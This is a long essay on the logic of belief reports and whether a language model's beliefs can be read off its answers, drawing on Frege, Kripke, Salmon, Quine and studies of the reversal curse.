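# Can a language model's beliefs be read off its answers? The problem of "believes that"

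## What it means that "believes that" is not truth-functional

A belief report is a sentence of the form "X believes that p", where p is a claim, as in "Mary believes that the moon is made of green cheese". Whether the report is true does not depend only on whether p is true, and replacing a name in p with another name for the same thing can make a true report false. Does the same hold when someone asks a language model (a system such as ChatGPT or Claude, trained on very large amounts of text to produce text) what it, its user or another system believes? How much can the answers then show about the model's own beliefs?

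Evidence for a belief report is different from what makes the report true. If Mary nods when a friend says that the moon is made of green cheese, her nod is some evidence that she believes it. The nod does not make the report of her belief true, since she may be nodding out of politeness. Logic deals with the truth of the report, and the evidence is hard to weigh until it is clear what the report claims.

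### Truth functions

A sentence's truth value is its being true or its being false. A truth function takes one or more truth values as input and returns exactly one truth value, always the same one for the same input. "And" works like this. Teaching notes from Texas A&M University use the sentence "It's cold and it's snowing", for which four lines exhaust the possibilities:

| First part ("cold") | Second part ("snowing") | Whole sentence |
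|---|---|---|
| False | False | False |
| False | True | False |
| True | False | False |
| True | True | True |

Anyone can fill in the last column from the first two, even without understanding the words "cold" and "snowing". An expression is truth-functional when the truth values of its parts fix the truth value of the whole. "And then" is not truth-functional. If she locked the door only once and left only once, then "She locked the door and then she left" and "She left and then she locked the door" have the same true parts, but at most one of them is true.

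"Mary believes that" attaches to a single sentence, so if it were truth-functional it would have to be a truth function with one input. There are only four of those:

| Input | Keeps the value | Reverses it | Always true | Always false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | False | True | False |
| False | False | True | True | False |

Now suppose Mary believes that Al Gore was President of the United States on April 20, 2000, but does not believe that the moon is made of green cheese. Both claims are false (Bill Clinton was President then), yet it is true that Mary believes the first and false that she believes the second.

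None of the four truth functions of a single input can give that result, because the input is False in both cases and the same input must give the same output. The function that keeps the value and the one that is always false both return False, which is the wrong answer in the Gore case. The function that reverses the value and the one that is always true both return True, which is the wrong answer in the cheese case.

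Two false claims are enough for the proof, but true claims behave no better. In an example from Occidental College's *Truth-functional vs. Non-truth-functional Operators*, a man called Ignat believes that grass is green, and it is also true that *Powder Magazine* rated Whistler/Blackcomb the top ski resort in 2016. Ignat may well not believe that, since he may not read about skiing at all. If Mary is like Ignat in this respect, every combination of truth and belief occurs:

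| Embedded claim | Is the claim true? | Is "Mary believes that p" true? |
|---|---|---|
| Grass is green | Yes | Yes |
| *Powder Magazine* rated Whistler/Blackcomb top in 2016 | Yes | No |
| Al Gore was President on April 20, 2000 | No | Yes |
| The moon is made of green cheese | No | No |

Mary does not believe that the magazine rated some other resort top, either, because she has no view. "Mary does not believe that p" and "Mary believes that not-p" are different reports, although in everyday English people often use the first form to mean the second. Someone who says "I don't believe it's raining" usually means that it is dry. So if the answer to "Does Mary believe that p?" is just "no", she may reject p or may never have considered it.

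### Three facts that are easy to run together

A belief report can differ in truth value from the claim it contains. The report of Mary's belief about Gore, for example, is true although the claim is false. This difference alone is not enough to distinguish "believes that" from a truth function. "It is not the case that" is a truth function precisely because it always reverses the truth value of the claim that follows it.

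"Believes that" is not truth-functional because replacing the claim that follows it with another of the same truth value can change whether the whole report is true. Suppose someone believes that Al Gore was president but does not believe that the moon is made of green cheese. Both claims are false, yet replacing the first with the second turns a true report of what that person believes into a false one.

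Swapping one name for another name of the same person can also seem to change whether a belief report is true. The standard example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports*, treats the Superman stories as fact. Lois Lane knows Clark Kent as a colleague and Superman as the hero she admires, but she has not realised that they are the same man. Outside belief reports the two names are interchangeable, so Superman is strong if and only if Clark Kent is strong. But "Lois believes that Superman is strong" is true, while "Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong" appears to be false.

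An ordinary rule of logic breaks down here. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* gives the rule that if a is b, one may replace "a" with "b" in a sentence that contains "a". Since Istanbul is Constantinople, and Istanbul straddles Europe and Asia, Constantinople straddles Europe and Asia. Applied to Lois, the rule leads from two truths to an apparent falsehood. A swap that changes a sentence's truth value is a substitution failure, and philosophers call a context where this happens opaque. Lois's ignorance explains why she does not draw the conclusion herself, but it does not remove the difficulty, because readers of the story know that Superman is Clark Kent and still seem to reach a falsehood by following the rule.

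Philosophers disagree about why the substitution fails, and some hold that it only seems to fail. On their view, Lois does believe that Clark Kent is strong but would not put it in those words. Mary's case does not depend on that dispute, because even someone who thinks the two names are always interchangeable has to grant that the claims about Gore's presidency and the green cheese are not.

A word can fail to be truth-functional and still allow two names for the same thing to be exchanged after it. "Necessarily" is an example. *Truth-functional connectives*, a chapter of the Open Logic Project's free logic textbook, compares two truths: that 2+2=4, and that Shostakovich wrote fifteen string quartets. The first is necessarily true, but the second is not, since Shostakovich might have died before finishing the last quartet. "Necessarily" is therefore not truth-functional. The Internet Encyclopedia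 of Philosophy follows the philosopher Saul Kripke's view that a proper name picks out the same object in every way things could have gone. On that view, whatever is necessarily true of Superman is necessarily true of Clark Kent, so the two names can be exchanged. Descriptions cannot always be exchanged in this way. Eight is the number of planets, and eight is necessarily greater than five, but the number of planets is not necessarily greater than five, since there might have been only four.

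There is still a connection between the two kinds of exchange, and the American philosopher W. V. Quine had an argument for it, which Jeff Speaks (2005), in *Quine on necessity, extensionality, and essentialism*, lays out in steps. In a slightly simplified form, it takes two true claims, p and q, of which p is necessarily true. Let S(p) be the set that contains the number 0 if p is true and contains nothing if p is false, and define S(q) in the same way. The claim p is then logically equivalent to the claim that S(p) = {0}. The argument runs:

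1. Necessarily, p.
2. Necessarily, S(p) = {0}, by exchanging logically equivalent claims.
3. S(p) and S(q) are the same set, because p and q are both true.
4. Necessarily, S(q) = {0}, by exchanging two terms for the same set.
5. Necessarily, q, by exchanging logically equivalent claims again.

Since q could be any truth, the argument would imply that Shostakovich necessarily wrote fifteen quartets. Quine rejected step 4 and concluded that "necessarily" is opaque. This fits Kripke's view of names, because "S(q)" looks like a name but is a description, and the set it picks out depends on whether q happens to be true.

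Logically equivalent claims do not seem to be interchangeable in belief reports. Mary can believe that grass is green without having any belief about sets. Steps 2 and 5 of the argument need such claims to be interchangeable, so we cannot use the same argument to infer that "believes that" is opaque from the fact that it is not truth-functional. The evidence that belief reports are opaque comes instead from the Lois example.

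### "Knows" as a comparison

"Know" can look truth-functional because it is factive, which means that "Mary knows that p" can be true only if p is true. *Factive verbs and factive mental states*, a post on a philosophy blog, explains that philosophers mostly use "factive" for this entailment. "See" is also factive when a "that"-clause follows it. "Believe" is not, as Mary's belief about Gore shows.

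For "Mary knows that", a false input always yields a false output. For example, nobody knows that eighty-four is a prime number, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001). A true input can yield either output, because Mary knows some truths but not others. If someone flips a coin and nobody ever checks how it landed, it may be true that it landed heads, but nobody knows it. "Knows that" is therefore not a truth function, since a truth function always gives the same output for the same input.

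Adding the truth value of the belief report does not settle whether someone knows the claim either. The same encyclopedia entry describes a man, William, who flips a coin and is confident for no reason that it will land tails, which it does. A friend who looks at the coin afterwards also believes that it landed tails. The claim is true and both of them believe it, but only the friend knows it. Most philosophers accept that knowledge requires true belief and something more, but they have not agreed on what else it requires.

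In 2010, Allan Hazlett took some ordinary uses of "know" as a sign that the verb is not factive. People say, for example, that spectators "knew" their team would lose, even though the team came back and won. Most epistemologists treat such remarks as exaggeration. The disagreement has some practical bearing on language models because their training text is full of ordinary usage, and a model may have learned the loose use of "know" along with the strict one.

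The expressions compare as follows:

| Expression | Can claims with the same truth value change places? | Can names of the same thing change places? |
|---|---|---|
| It is not the case that | Yes | Yes |
| Necessarily | No | Yes, if they are proper names |
| Mary knows that | No | Not always, on the usual view |
| Mary believes that | No | Not always, on the usual view |

### Two readings of a belief report

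People who first deny that Lois believes Clark Kent can fly sometimes change their minds when pressed, because she has watched the man fly and the man is Clark Kent. One explanation is that the belief report has two readings. The first, *de dicto* (Latin for "about what is said"), concerns the claim as worded, in terms Lois herself would accept. The second, *de re* ("about the thing"), concerns the man, and the speaker may pick him out in any convenient way.

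The difference is plainest where no name is involved. Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, took the sentence "Ralph believes that someone is a spy" and wrote it in two ways, with "∃x" for "there is someone, x, such that":

- Ralph believes that ∃x (x is a spy).
- ∃x (Ralph believes that x is a spy).

In the upper line, the *de dicto* reading, Ralph believes that there are spies, as most people do. In the lower line, the *de re* reading, there is a particular person whom Ralph believes to be a spy.

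Quine then extended the Ralph example. Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously, and believes he is a spy. Ralph also knows of a respected, grey-haired man named Bernard J. Ortcutt, whom he once saw at the beach, and would sincerely say that Ortcutt is not a spy. Unknown to Ralph, the two are the same man. Ralph therefore believes *de re* that Ortcutt is a spy, since Ortcutt is the man in the brown hat, but he does not believe it *de dicto*. He also believes of Ortcutt, *de re*, that he is not a spy. Quine did not think Ralph was contradicting himself, because it does not follow that Ralph believes of anyone that he is both a spy and not a spy.

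A *de re* report can therefore be true of someone who sincerely rejects the sentence inside it. Such a rejection counts heavily against the report on a *de dicto* reading, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that on a *de re* reading it is not even a provisional reason to think the report false.

Michael Nelson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction*, separates three meanings of the two labels. A report can count as *de re* because a pronoun inside the "that"-clause refers back to a term outside it, because swapping terms for the same thing doesn't change the report's truth value, or because the report ascribes a property directly to the thing itself. The second meaning is the most useful for judging answers, since we can test it by swapping the terms. Suppose Sally sees a man laughing across the room and thinks "He is happy", without recognising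 him as her brother Bill. "Sally's brother is such that Sally believes that he is happy" is true, and it stays true with "Bill" in place of "Sally's brother". But it does not follow that "Sally believes that her brother is happy" is true.

The question of whether Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy therefore has two defensible answers. Before marking a language model wrong for giving either one, a tester has to decide which reading the question calls for, or word it so that only one reading is possible.

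### Three questions to put to a model

Suppose Mary has told a language model what she thinks about each of the four claims in the table above. There are three ways to ask the model about each claim.

"Is it true that p?" is a bare question, a question about the claim itself. The correct answer depends only on the world, not on what the model believes, though the model's beliefs may affect the answer it gives.

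"Does Mary believe that p?" is an embedded question, and the answer attributes a belief to her. The correct answer depends on Mary's state of mind, not on whether p is true or on the model's own view of p. For the claim about Gore, the correct answer is "no" to the bare question but "yes" to the question about Mary.

"Do you believe that p?" is also an embedded question, but it calls for a self-report about the model's beliefs. The correct answer depends on whatever it is about the model's state that could amount to believing p. If a model has no beliefs, the correct answer is "no" for every claim, including those for which it answers the bare question correctly. Such a model can still be a good source of information, just as a railway timetable is a good source on trains without believing anything.

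Swapping one name for another name of the same person can change whether a belief report is true only if the name comes after the word "that". If Lois Lane is the best reporter in the city, then whatever Lois believes, the best reporter in the city believes. So "Do you believe that p?" and "Does X believe that p?", where X is the name of the model that is answering, have the same correct answer, as long as "you" and the name refer to the same thing. A model that does not recognise the name as its own could still answer them differently, in which case at least one of its answers would be wrong.

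The result of any test depends heavily on which claims it uses. A system that ignored the words "Does Mary believe that" and always answered the bare question would correctly say "yes" about the grass and "no" about the green cheese. It would go wrong only about the ski resort and Gore, where Mary's belief differs from the truth. A test built entirely from things that everybody knows and things that nobody believes would give this system full marks, even though it had no grasp of belief reports.

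Self-reports are harder to test because the tester has no answer key. The tester can look up the answer to the bare question about Gore in a reference book, and the author of a made-up story about Mary decides what she believes, but nobody has a comparable way to look up what a model believes. One could treat the model's own answer as the key by relying on the disquotation principle, which says that anyone who sincerely, reflectively and competently accepts a sentence believes what it expresses. But the principle was framed with human speakers in mind, and anyone applying it to a model must first explain what it would be for a model to answer sincerely.

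## The view that the logic of belief reports blocks the inference

A model that answers thousands of factual questions correctly seems to believe what it gets right. One objection to this inference relies on logic alone. "Believes that" is not truth-functional, so a list of true claims doesn't settle which of them anyone believes. If this were enough to block the inference from answers to beliefs, we could know without examining a model that its answers cannot reveal what it believes.

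The philosophers who supplied the materials for this objection were writing about people. The argument below is a reconstruction that applies their work to models, and none of them put it forward in this form:

1. The correct answer to a bare question about p depends only on whether p is true.
2. A record of a model's correct answers therefore shows which claims are true and how often the model's answers match them.
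3. Whether p is true does not fix whether the model believes that p.
4. One belief does not fix the others either, because a believer can accept a claim under one name and reject it under another, or accept a claim and miss what follows from it.
5. So the record does not show what the model believes.

If the argument works, it blocks three inferences:

- from "p is true and the model is accurate" to "the model believes that p";
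- from "the model believes that p" to its belief in the same claim under another name;
- from "the model believes that p" to its belief in whatever follows from p.

Accuracy does not logically entail belief. If a model answers 95 per cent of geography questions correctly, the truth of p does not show whether p is among the 5 per cent it gets wrong. Even perfect accuracy would not entail belief, as the railway timetable example shows.

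The inference from a belief to its consequences is more tempting, because people usually believe some of the consequences of what they believe. They cannot believe all of them, or anyone who believed the axioms of arithmetic would believe every theorem. Salmon (1989), in *Illogical Belief*, considered a much more cautious principle, on which if a rational person believes p, is wondering about q, and fully realises that q trivially follows from p, then given time to reflect they will either come to believe q or give up p. Salmon granted that the principle is compelling and largely uncontroversial, but argued that it fails in cases like Lois Lane's, where a person does not recognise one thing under two names.

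### What happens when the name changes

Suppose a model accepts "Mark Twain was born in Missouri" and rejects "Samuel Clemens was born in Missouri". Twain was Clemens's pen name, so the two sentences are about the same man, and both are true. Whether the model believes that Clemens was born in Missouri depends on how belief reports work, and philosophers have at least four accounts of them.

The German logician Gottlob Frege, in *On Sense and Reference* (1892), distinguished what a name refers to from its sense, which includes the way the name presents that thing. "The evening star" and "the morning star" refer to the same planet but differ in sense. Frege held that words in reported speech refer to their usual senses instead of their usual objects. After "believes that", "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" therefore refer to different ways of thinking about the same man. As the Stanford Encyclopedia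 of Philosophy points out, this preserves the rule that names for the same thing can be swapped, because the two names refer to different things inside a belief report. On Frege's account, the model believes one thing and rejects another, so it does not contradict itself.

It is hard to say whose sense of a word counts in a belief report. "Many people believe that Tom McKay will solve an important problem in physics" can be true even if those people all think of McKay in different ways. If McKay himself says "Alice believes that I will solve an important problem in physics", the word "I" shows nothing about how Alice thinks of him. In his doctoral thesis, *How we ascribe beliefs to others*, Jones (2008) objected that Frege's theory is so restrictive that it makes it a mystery how anyone can report another person's beliefs. The problem is no easier with a model. A tester who writes "the model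 believes that Mark Twain was born in Missouri" uses the name with the tester's own sense, and would need some reason to think that the model attaches a similar sense to it.

In 1962 the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proposed an account that uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Tancredi and Sharvit (2022), in *Belief or consequences*, give its truth condition: "a believes that p" is true if and only if the totality of a's beliefs entails p. Let B be the set of worlds in which everything that a believes is true, and let [p] be the set of worlds in which p is true. Then:

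"a believes that p" is true if and only if B ⊆ [p],

where "⊆" means that every world in the first set is also in the second. Now suppose that q follows from p. Every world in [p] is then also in [q], so if B ⊆ [p], then B ⊆ [q] as well. On this condition everyone believes all the logical consequences of their beliefs, and everyone believes every truth of mathematics, since those truths hold in all worlds.

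Hintikka's condition gives even worse results for someone with inconsistent beliefs. No world makes all of them true, so B is empty. Since the empty set is a subset of every set, the person counts as believing every proposition. Tancredi and Sharvit imagine a pupil, also called Mary, who writes in a test that 2+2 = 1+4 and that 1+4 = 7. It is fair to say she believes that 2+2 = 7. But the condition also implies that she believes iⁱ (where i is the square root of −1) is a real number, and that she believes it is an imaginary one, though she has never heard of either kind of number.

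The same thing happens to the model if, as Kripke held, a name picks out the same person in every world. The Twain sentence and the Clemens sentence are then true in exactly the same worlds, so a model that believes one and disbelieves the other has an empty B and believes everything. A defender could let the two names pick out different people in some worlds, but the model would still believe every consequence of its beliefs. These results are a good reason to think that the step from beliefs to their consequences, which Hintikka's condition permits, is invalid.

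Some consequences do carry over, though. Tancredi and Sharvit propose that a belief report is true when the person judging it could infer the embedded claim by accepting particular beliefs of the believer for the sake of argument and combining them with the judge's own beliefs. Mary wrote that 2+2 = 1+4, and the judge knows that 1+4 = 5, so "Mary believes that 2+2 = 5" can be true, even though Mary would presumably have answered 7. On this view, what a model believes can depend partly on what the person describing it knows.

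Salmon denied that swapping two names for the same person can change whether a belief report is true. On his view, which descends from Bertrand Russell's, a name contributes only its bearer to a claim. The Twain sentence and the Clemens sentence therefore express the same claim, and anyone who believes it under one name believes it under the other. It even follows that Lois believes that Clark Kent is Superman, because she accepts "Superman is Superman", which expresses the same claim.

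To explain how rational people can nonetheless accept one sentence and reject the other, Salmon analysed belief as a relation among three things, BEL(A, p, x), in which A is the believer, p is the claim, and x is a "guise", a way in which A takes the claim:

- A believes p if and only if BEL(A, p, x) holds for *some* guise x under which A is familiar with p.
- A withholds belief from p if and only if BEL(A, p, x) fails for *some* guise x under which A is familiar with p.

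The model believes that Clemens was born in Missouri and also withholds belief from that claim, and the two are compatible. Salmon argued that ordinary speakers deny such belief reports partly because they mistake a refusal of one wording for a lack of belief. He thought they also deny them because they use belief reports to convey the wording the believer would accept, although that wording is not part of what the reports strictly mean.

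On Salmon's conditions, a model's sincere "yes" under any guise is enough for belief, but a sincere "no" shows only that the model withholds belief under that guise. To show that the model lacks the belief altogether, a tester would have to try every guise under which the model is familiar with the claim.

Crimmins and Perry (1989), in *The Prince and the Phone Booth*, wanted to keep Salmon's view of what the embedded sentence expresses without calling so many ordinary judgements mistaken. In their example, from Twain's *The Prince and the Pauper*, Miles Hendon meets Prince Edward Tudor, who is dressed in rags, and does not bow. It seems true that Miles believed that Edward Tudor was of royal blood, and also true that he did not believe that *he*, the boy in front of him, was of royal blood. Crimmins and Perry accept both. They hold that Miles has two "notions" of Edward, particular things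 in his mind that he has never connected. A belief report is partly about one of these notions, although the speaker does not mention it, much as "It's raining" is usually about a particular place even if nobody names it. Changing the name in a report usually changes which notion the report is about.

On this account, "The model believes that Clemens was born in Missouri" is true if the speaker is talking about the notion behind the model's answers about Twain, and false if they mean the one behind its answers about Clemens. This assumes that the model has anything like notions, and whether it does depends on its internal workings.

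### Kripke's Pierre

Kripke (1979), in *A Puzzle about Belief*, described a case in which the trouble seems to arise without any exchange of names. Pierre grows up in France speaking only French. He hears about a famous distant city, "Londres", and comes to say "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to an ugly part of London and learns English from his neighbours, without translating. He calls the city "London" and thinks it is a different place from Londres. He sincerely says "London is not pretty", but he has not changed his mind about Londres.

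Three principles lead from Pierre's words to his beliefs, and Sider, in *Kripke's Puzzle about Belief*, sets them out in notes for students. One is the disquotation principle. Another is a stronger version of it, on which a speaker who is not holding back will be disposed to accept a sentence if and only if he believes what it says. The last is that an accurate translation of a true sentence is true. With these, the puzzle takes three steps:

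1. Pierre accepts "Londres est jolie", so he believes that London is pretty.
2. Pierre accepts "London is not pretty", so he believes that London is not pretty.
3. Pierre does not accept "London is pretty", so he does not believe that London is pretty.

Steps 1 and 3 contradict each other. Steps 1 and 2 are consistent, but together they attribute contradictory beliefs to Pierre, who, Kripke adds, may be a leading logician. Pierre could not find his mistake by logic alone, because he lacks a fact about geography.

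Nobody has swapped one name for another, except in translating "Londres". Kripke concluded that whatever causes this puzzle may also cause the problems that philosophers usually blame on substitution. In Sider's notes, almost the same steps lead to the conclusion that Lois believes that Superman can fly but doesn't believe that Clark can. In the reconstructed argument, the trouble with names is a fact about the logic of belief reports. If Kripke is right, the trouble may lie instead in the principles that people use to infer someone's beliefs from their answers.

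In *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, David Lewis (1981) accepted that Pierre believes that London is pretty and also believes that London is not pretty, yet is not inconsistent. To show how, Lewis described a possible world in which the pretty city Pierre had heard about was Bristol, which had changed its name to "Londer" ("Londres" in French), while London itself had fallen into ruin. Nothing in that world would surprise Pierre, yet London is not pretty there. Lewis inferred that the words after "believes that" do not always express what the person believes. Pierre's belief is about whatever plays a certain role in his life, which happens to be London.

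Salmon (1995), in *Being of Two Minds*, concluded instead that Pierre both believes and disbelieves the same claim. He added an Italian name, "Londra", which Pierre takes to name a third city. Pierre has no opinion about that city, so he also suspends judgement on the claim. Crimmins and Perry held that "Pierre believes that London is pretty" is true about one of his notions and false about the other. Jones argued that a belief report answers a question from someone with particular interests and background knowledge, and is true or false only in relation to that question.

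A tester who asks a model the same question in French and in English and gets opposite answers is in the same position as Pierre's friends. There may be no single answer to whether the model believes that London is pretty, even though it is clear which sentences the model accepted.

### The reversal curse

Language models provide a real example of knowledge that depends on how one asks. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named a parent in 79 per cent of cases. They then took the 1,573 resulting pairs of parent and child and asked GPT-4 to name the child, given the parent. It did so for only 33 per cent of the pairs, even though it had ten attempts at each question and needed only one right answer. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not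 name Tom Cruise as her son.

Nobody outside OpenAI knew exactly what GPT-4 had been trained on, so Berglund and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", wrote each in 30 different ways, always keeping the name and description in the same order, and trained an older model, GPT-3, further on these sentences. For facts that put the description first, the model was right 96.7 per cent of the time when given the description and asked for the name, as in training, but 0.1 per cent of the time when given the name and asked for the description. For facts that put the name first, the figures were 50 per cent in the training order and zero in reverse, where the model gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one.

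The models could easily infer "B is A" when "A is B" was in the prompt, so they could follow the logic. They failed only when they had to recall the fact from training. Berglund and colleagues also noted that a model might have inferred the reversed fact and still not produce it, because training teaches a model to predict what people would write, which need not be true.

The reversal curse is a better example of a failure to draw consequences than of a substitution failure like Lois's. "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" is a description, not a second name for Hawthorne, and the questions about Tom Cruise use the same two names in both directions. However, *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that exchanging A and B does not always produce something that follows from the original. The cases also differ in that Lois rejects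 the claim that Clark Kent is strong, whereas GPT-4 only failed to come up with Tom Cruise's name.

The gap has since narrowed considerably. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked which facts each model could complete when given the preceding text, and then questioned it about those facts. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of them when the question followed the order of the original text and 74 per cent when the question reversed it. When the model could reason at length before answering, the gap shrank from 9 percentage points to 2.

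The disadvantage disappeared in multiple-choice questions. Nine of the 13 models did better on reversed questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the connection in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one. Anyone who concluded that a model lacked a belief because it failed an open question would often have had to withdraw that conclusion after a multiple-choice test.

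Controlled experiments in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) suggest that models fail to reverse facts because of the order of words in training, not because they fail to understand inverse relations. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, replaced names with a single symbol for each person or thing and found that ordinary models then learned to reverse facts well. They suspect that a model working with names represents a person one way when processing text about them and another way when predicting their name, and does not connect the two. If so, the model is a little like Miles Hendon with his two notions of the prince, although the model's representation changes with the person's role in the sentence, not with the name.

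Some changes to training reduce the problem. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to a small model's training data. These sentences give a human reader no information, but they raised the model's success on reversed questions from almost zero to 50 per cent.

A model may get better at answering reversed questions without joining the two directions into one fact. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained small models to fill in blanked-out words. This raised success on reversed questions about fictional celebrities from near zero to 45 per cent in one model and 86.4 per cent in another. They then compared the models' internal activations for each fact and its reverse, and found them far apart. In one of the two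 models, a probe (a simple classifier trained on such activations) could not distinguish a fact paired with its reverse from a pair of unrelated facts. This suggests that the model stores a fact and its reverse separately, though the two may be linked in a way too complicated for such a simple probe to detect.

### Why "said that" tells against the argument

These cases support the claim that the three inferences are invalid, but they do not rule out answers as evidence of belief. A comparison with "said that" explains why.

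Three inferences that fail for "believes that" also fail for "said that", yet a clear recording settles what a witness said. First, "The witness said that the car was red" is not truth-functional. We can't replace "the car was red" with just any sentence that has the same truth value, since a witness can say one false thing without saying another. Second, we can't freely swap two names for the same person, because a witness who said that Superman was at the bank may never have said that Clark Kent was. Third, we can't infer that a witness said everything that follows from what they said.

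A truth-functional expression can also appear in a sentence whose truth is impossible to discover. "It is not the case that" is truth-functional, but nobody can find out whether "It is not the case that the Milky Way contains an even number of stars" is true. Whether an expression is truth-functional therefore has no bearing on how hard it is to discover whether a sentence containing it is true.

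The reconstructed argument wrongly treats a record of answers as only a list of truths. But the model's answering "yes" when asked whether p is also a fact about the model, and it can be as good evidence that the model believes p when p is false as when p is true.

A defender might reply that the recording captures the act of saying, whereas an answer is at best a sign of a belief. That difference is real, but it has nothing to do with truth functions. Doctors also have to work from signs, even though "The patient has an infection" contains no embedded claim. An answer supports a belief report if the model is more likely to give it with the belief than without it. If a model says "yes" nine times in ten when it believes a claim and three times in ten when it does not, a "yes" triples the odds that it believes the claim. Logic alone is not enough to estimate those two rates, which also requires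 a view of what belief in a model would be and how the model's answers depend on it.

Even the step from accuracy to belief can be defended as a probable inference. If a model's answers usually express its beliefs, and 95 per cent of its answers in some field are correct, then learning that a claim in that field is true is a reason to expect that the model believes it. This reasoning depends mostly on the assumption that the model's answers usually express its beliefs, which the logic of belief reports can neither establish nor refute.

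Still, a test supports a belief report only in the wording that the tester used. If a model accepts the sentence about Twain, that supports "The model believes that Mark Twain was born in Missouri" but not necessarily the same report with Clemens's name in place of Twain's. On Frege's account the second report could be false, and on Crimmins and Perry's its truth depends on which notion the speaker means. On Salmon's account it would be true, but anyone who used it to predict the model's answer to a question about Clemens would get the prediction wrong.

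A belief report that repeats the model's words can also mislead if the model uses one of them in an unusual sense. Tancredi and Sharvit describe a man named Hal who says that 26 is prime because he thinks "prime" means "one less than a cube". He believes that 26 is prime in his sense of the word, but not in the usual sense.

Testers perhaps don't need to be very strict about wording when they use ordinary paraphrases of encyclopedic facts. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that stayed close to the source text with more natural rewordings, and none of their 104 statistical tests showed a significant difference. Reversing the question did make a difference. A tester who wants to make a broader claim than a single wording supports can ask again with another name for the same thing, in the other direction or in another language. If the answers conflict, the tester can still report each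 one with its wording, just as Pierre's friends can report that he accepts the French sentence and rejects the English one before they decide what he believes about London.

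## The view that a sincere answer shows what the model believes

Pierre's friends work out what he believes from the sentences he accepts, as people do with one another every day. The obvious way to find out what a language model believes is to ask it and assume that it believes what it sincerely says. Whether that works depends on what would count as a sincere answer from a model.

### The disquotation principle and its converse

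Kripke held that if a normal English speaker, on reflection, sincerely assents to a sentence, then the speaker believes what it says. His conditions exclude cases where someone says "yes" without having the belief. A normal speaker is competent and uses the words in their standard sense, which Hal did not do when he called 26 prime. Reflection guards against slips and inattention, and sincerity excludes lying, acting and irony. Salmon adds in *A Note on Kripke's Puzzle about Belief* that the circumstances must be normal.

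Kripke also left out sentences with words such as "you", since a person who accepts "You are wonderful" need not believe that whoever reads the sentence is wonderful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes such sentences by tying the principle to a context. That version also covers "I believe that p", which a tester needs to ask a model about its own beliefs.

By the converse principle, someone who sincerely, reflectively and competently denies a sentence, or declines to accept it, does not believe what it states. Kripke's combined version of the two principles also requires that the speaker not be reticent, because people keep their beliefs to themselves out of shyness, secrecy or a wish not to offend.

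The converse is more doubtful. On Salmon's account it is false, because a person can decline to accept a claim under one guise while believing it under another. Kripke pointed out that the converse is often unnecessary. If Mary sincerely accepts "The moon is not made of green cheese", the first principle implies that she believes the moon is not made of green cheese. If she is logical enough not to believe flat contradictions, she does not also believe that it is.

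Both principles set out when someone's assent or refusal to assent is good enough evidence to rely on about what they believe. They don't explain what makes a belief report true.

### Looking at the world to answer a question about oneself

The British philosopher Gareth Evans argued in 1982 that people find out what they believe by considering the world rather than by looking inward. If someone asks him whether he thinks there will be a third world war, he wrote, he has to attend to "precisely the same outward phenomena" as if the question were whether there will be one (quoted on the University of St Andrews website). He would think about armies and treaties, for example. Philosophers call this the transparency of belief.

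Together with Kripke's principles, it explains why a sincere speaker gives matching answers to the bare question and to the embedded question about herself. Suppose that she is also reflective, competent and not reticent:

1. She says "yes" to "Is it true that p?" if and only if she believes that p.
2. She says "yes" to "Do you believe that p?" if and only if she believes that she believes that p.
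3. She believes that she believes that p if and only if she believes that p.
4. So she says "yes" to one question if and only if she says "yes" to the other.

The first two steps apply disquotation and its converse, first to "p" and then to "I believe that p". Step 3 relies on Evans's observation, and philosophers still argue about what justifies this step. *The Puzzle of Transparency* asks how the facts about p can settle what I believe if p is not about my mind. *Seeing Through Ourselves* (2025), on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), points out that Evans did very little to explain why his method yields knowledge. Stoljar (2019) tries to derive Evans's observation from the idea that, given certain background conditions, a rational person in a conscious state is required to believe that she is in it.

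Even if step 3 holds without exception, "I believe that" is still not truth-functional. The argument is about which answers she gives, not about which answers are correct. For the four claims that Mary has views on, or fails to have views on, the two come apart:

| Claim | Correct answer to "Is it true?" | Mary's answer | Correct answer to "Do you believe it?" | Mary's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
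| Grass is green | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Powder Magazine* rated Whistler/Blackcomb top in 2016 | Yes | I don't know | No | No |
| Al Gore was President on April 20, 2000 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The moon is made of green cheese | No | No | No | No |

The claims about Gore and the cheese rule out a truth function here just as they did for "Mary believes that". Mary correctly reports what she believes about Gore even though the belief is false, and she cannot see her mistake because every claim she believes looks true to her. The ski resort example also shows that only the "yes" answers have to match. A tester who allows only "yes" or "no" will force Mary to guess on the bare question, and the wording of the test may then produce a disagreement.

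Mary can say of her younger self, "Gore was not President, but I believed that he was." She cannot sensibly say the same about herself now. The philosopher G. E. Moore drew attention to such sentences in 1942, and the standard example is "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves can be true together, because it can rain without the speaker believing it. If B(p) stands for "I believe that p", the sentence has the form p ∧ ¬B(p), where "∧" means "and" and "¬" means "not". Philosophers call this the omissive form, to distinguish it from the commissive form p ∧ B(¬p), as in "It is raining, but I believe that it isn't."

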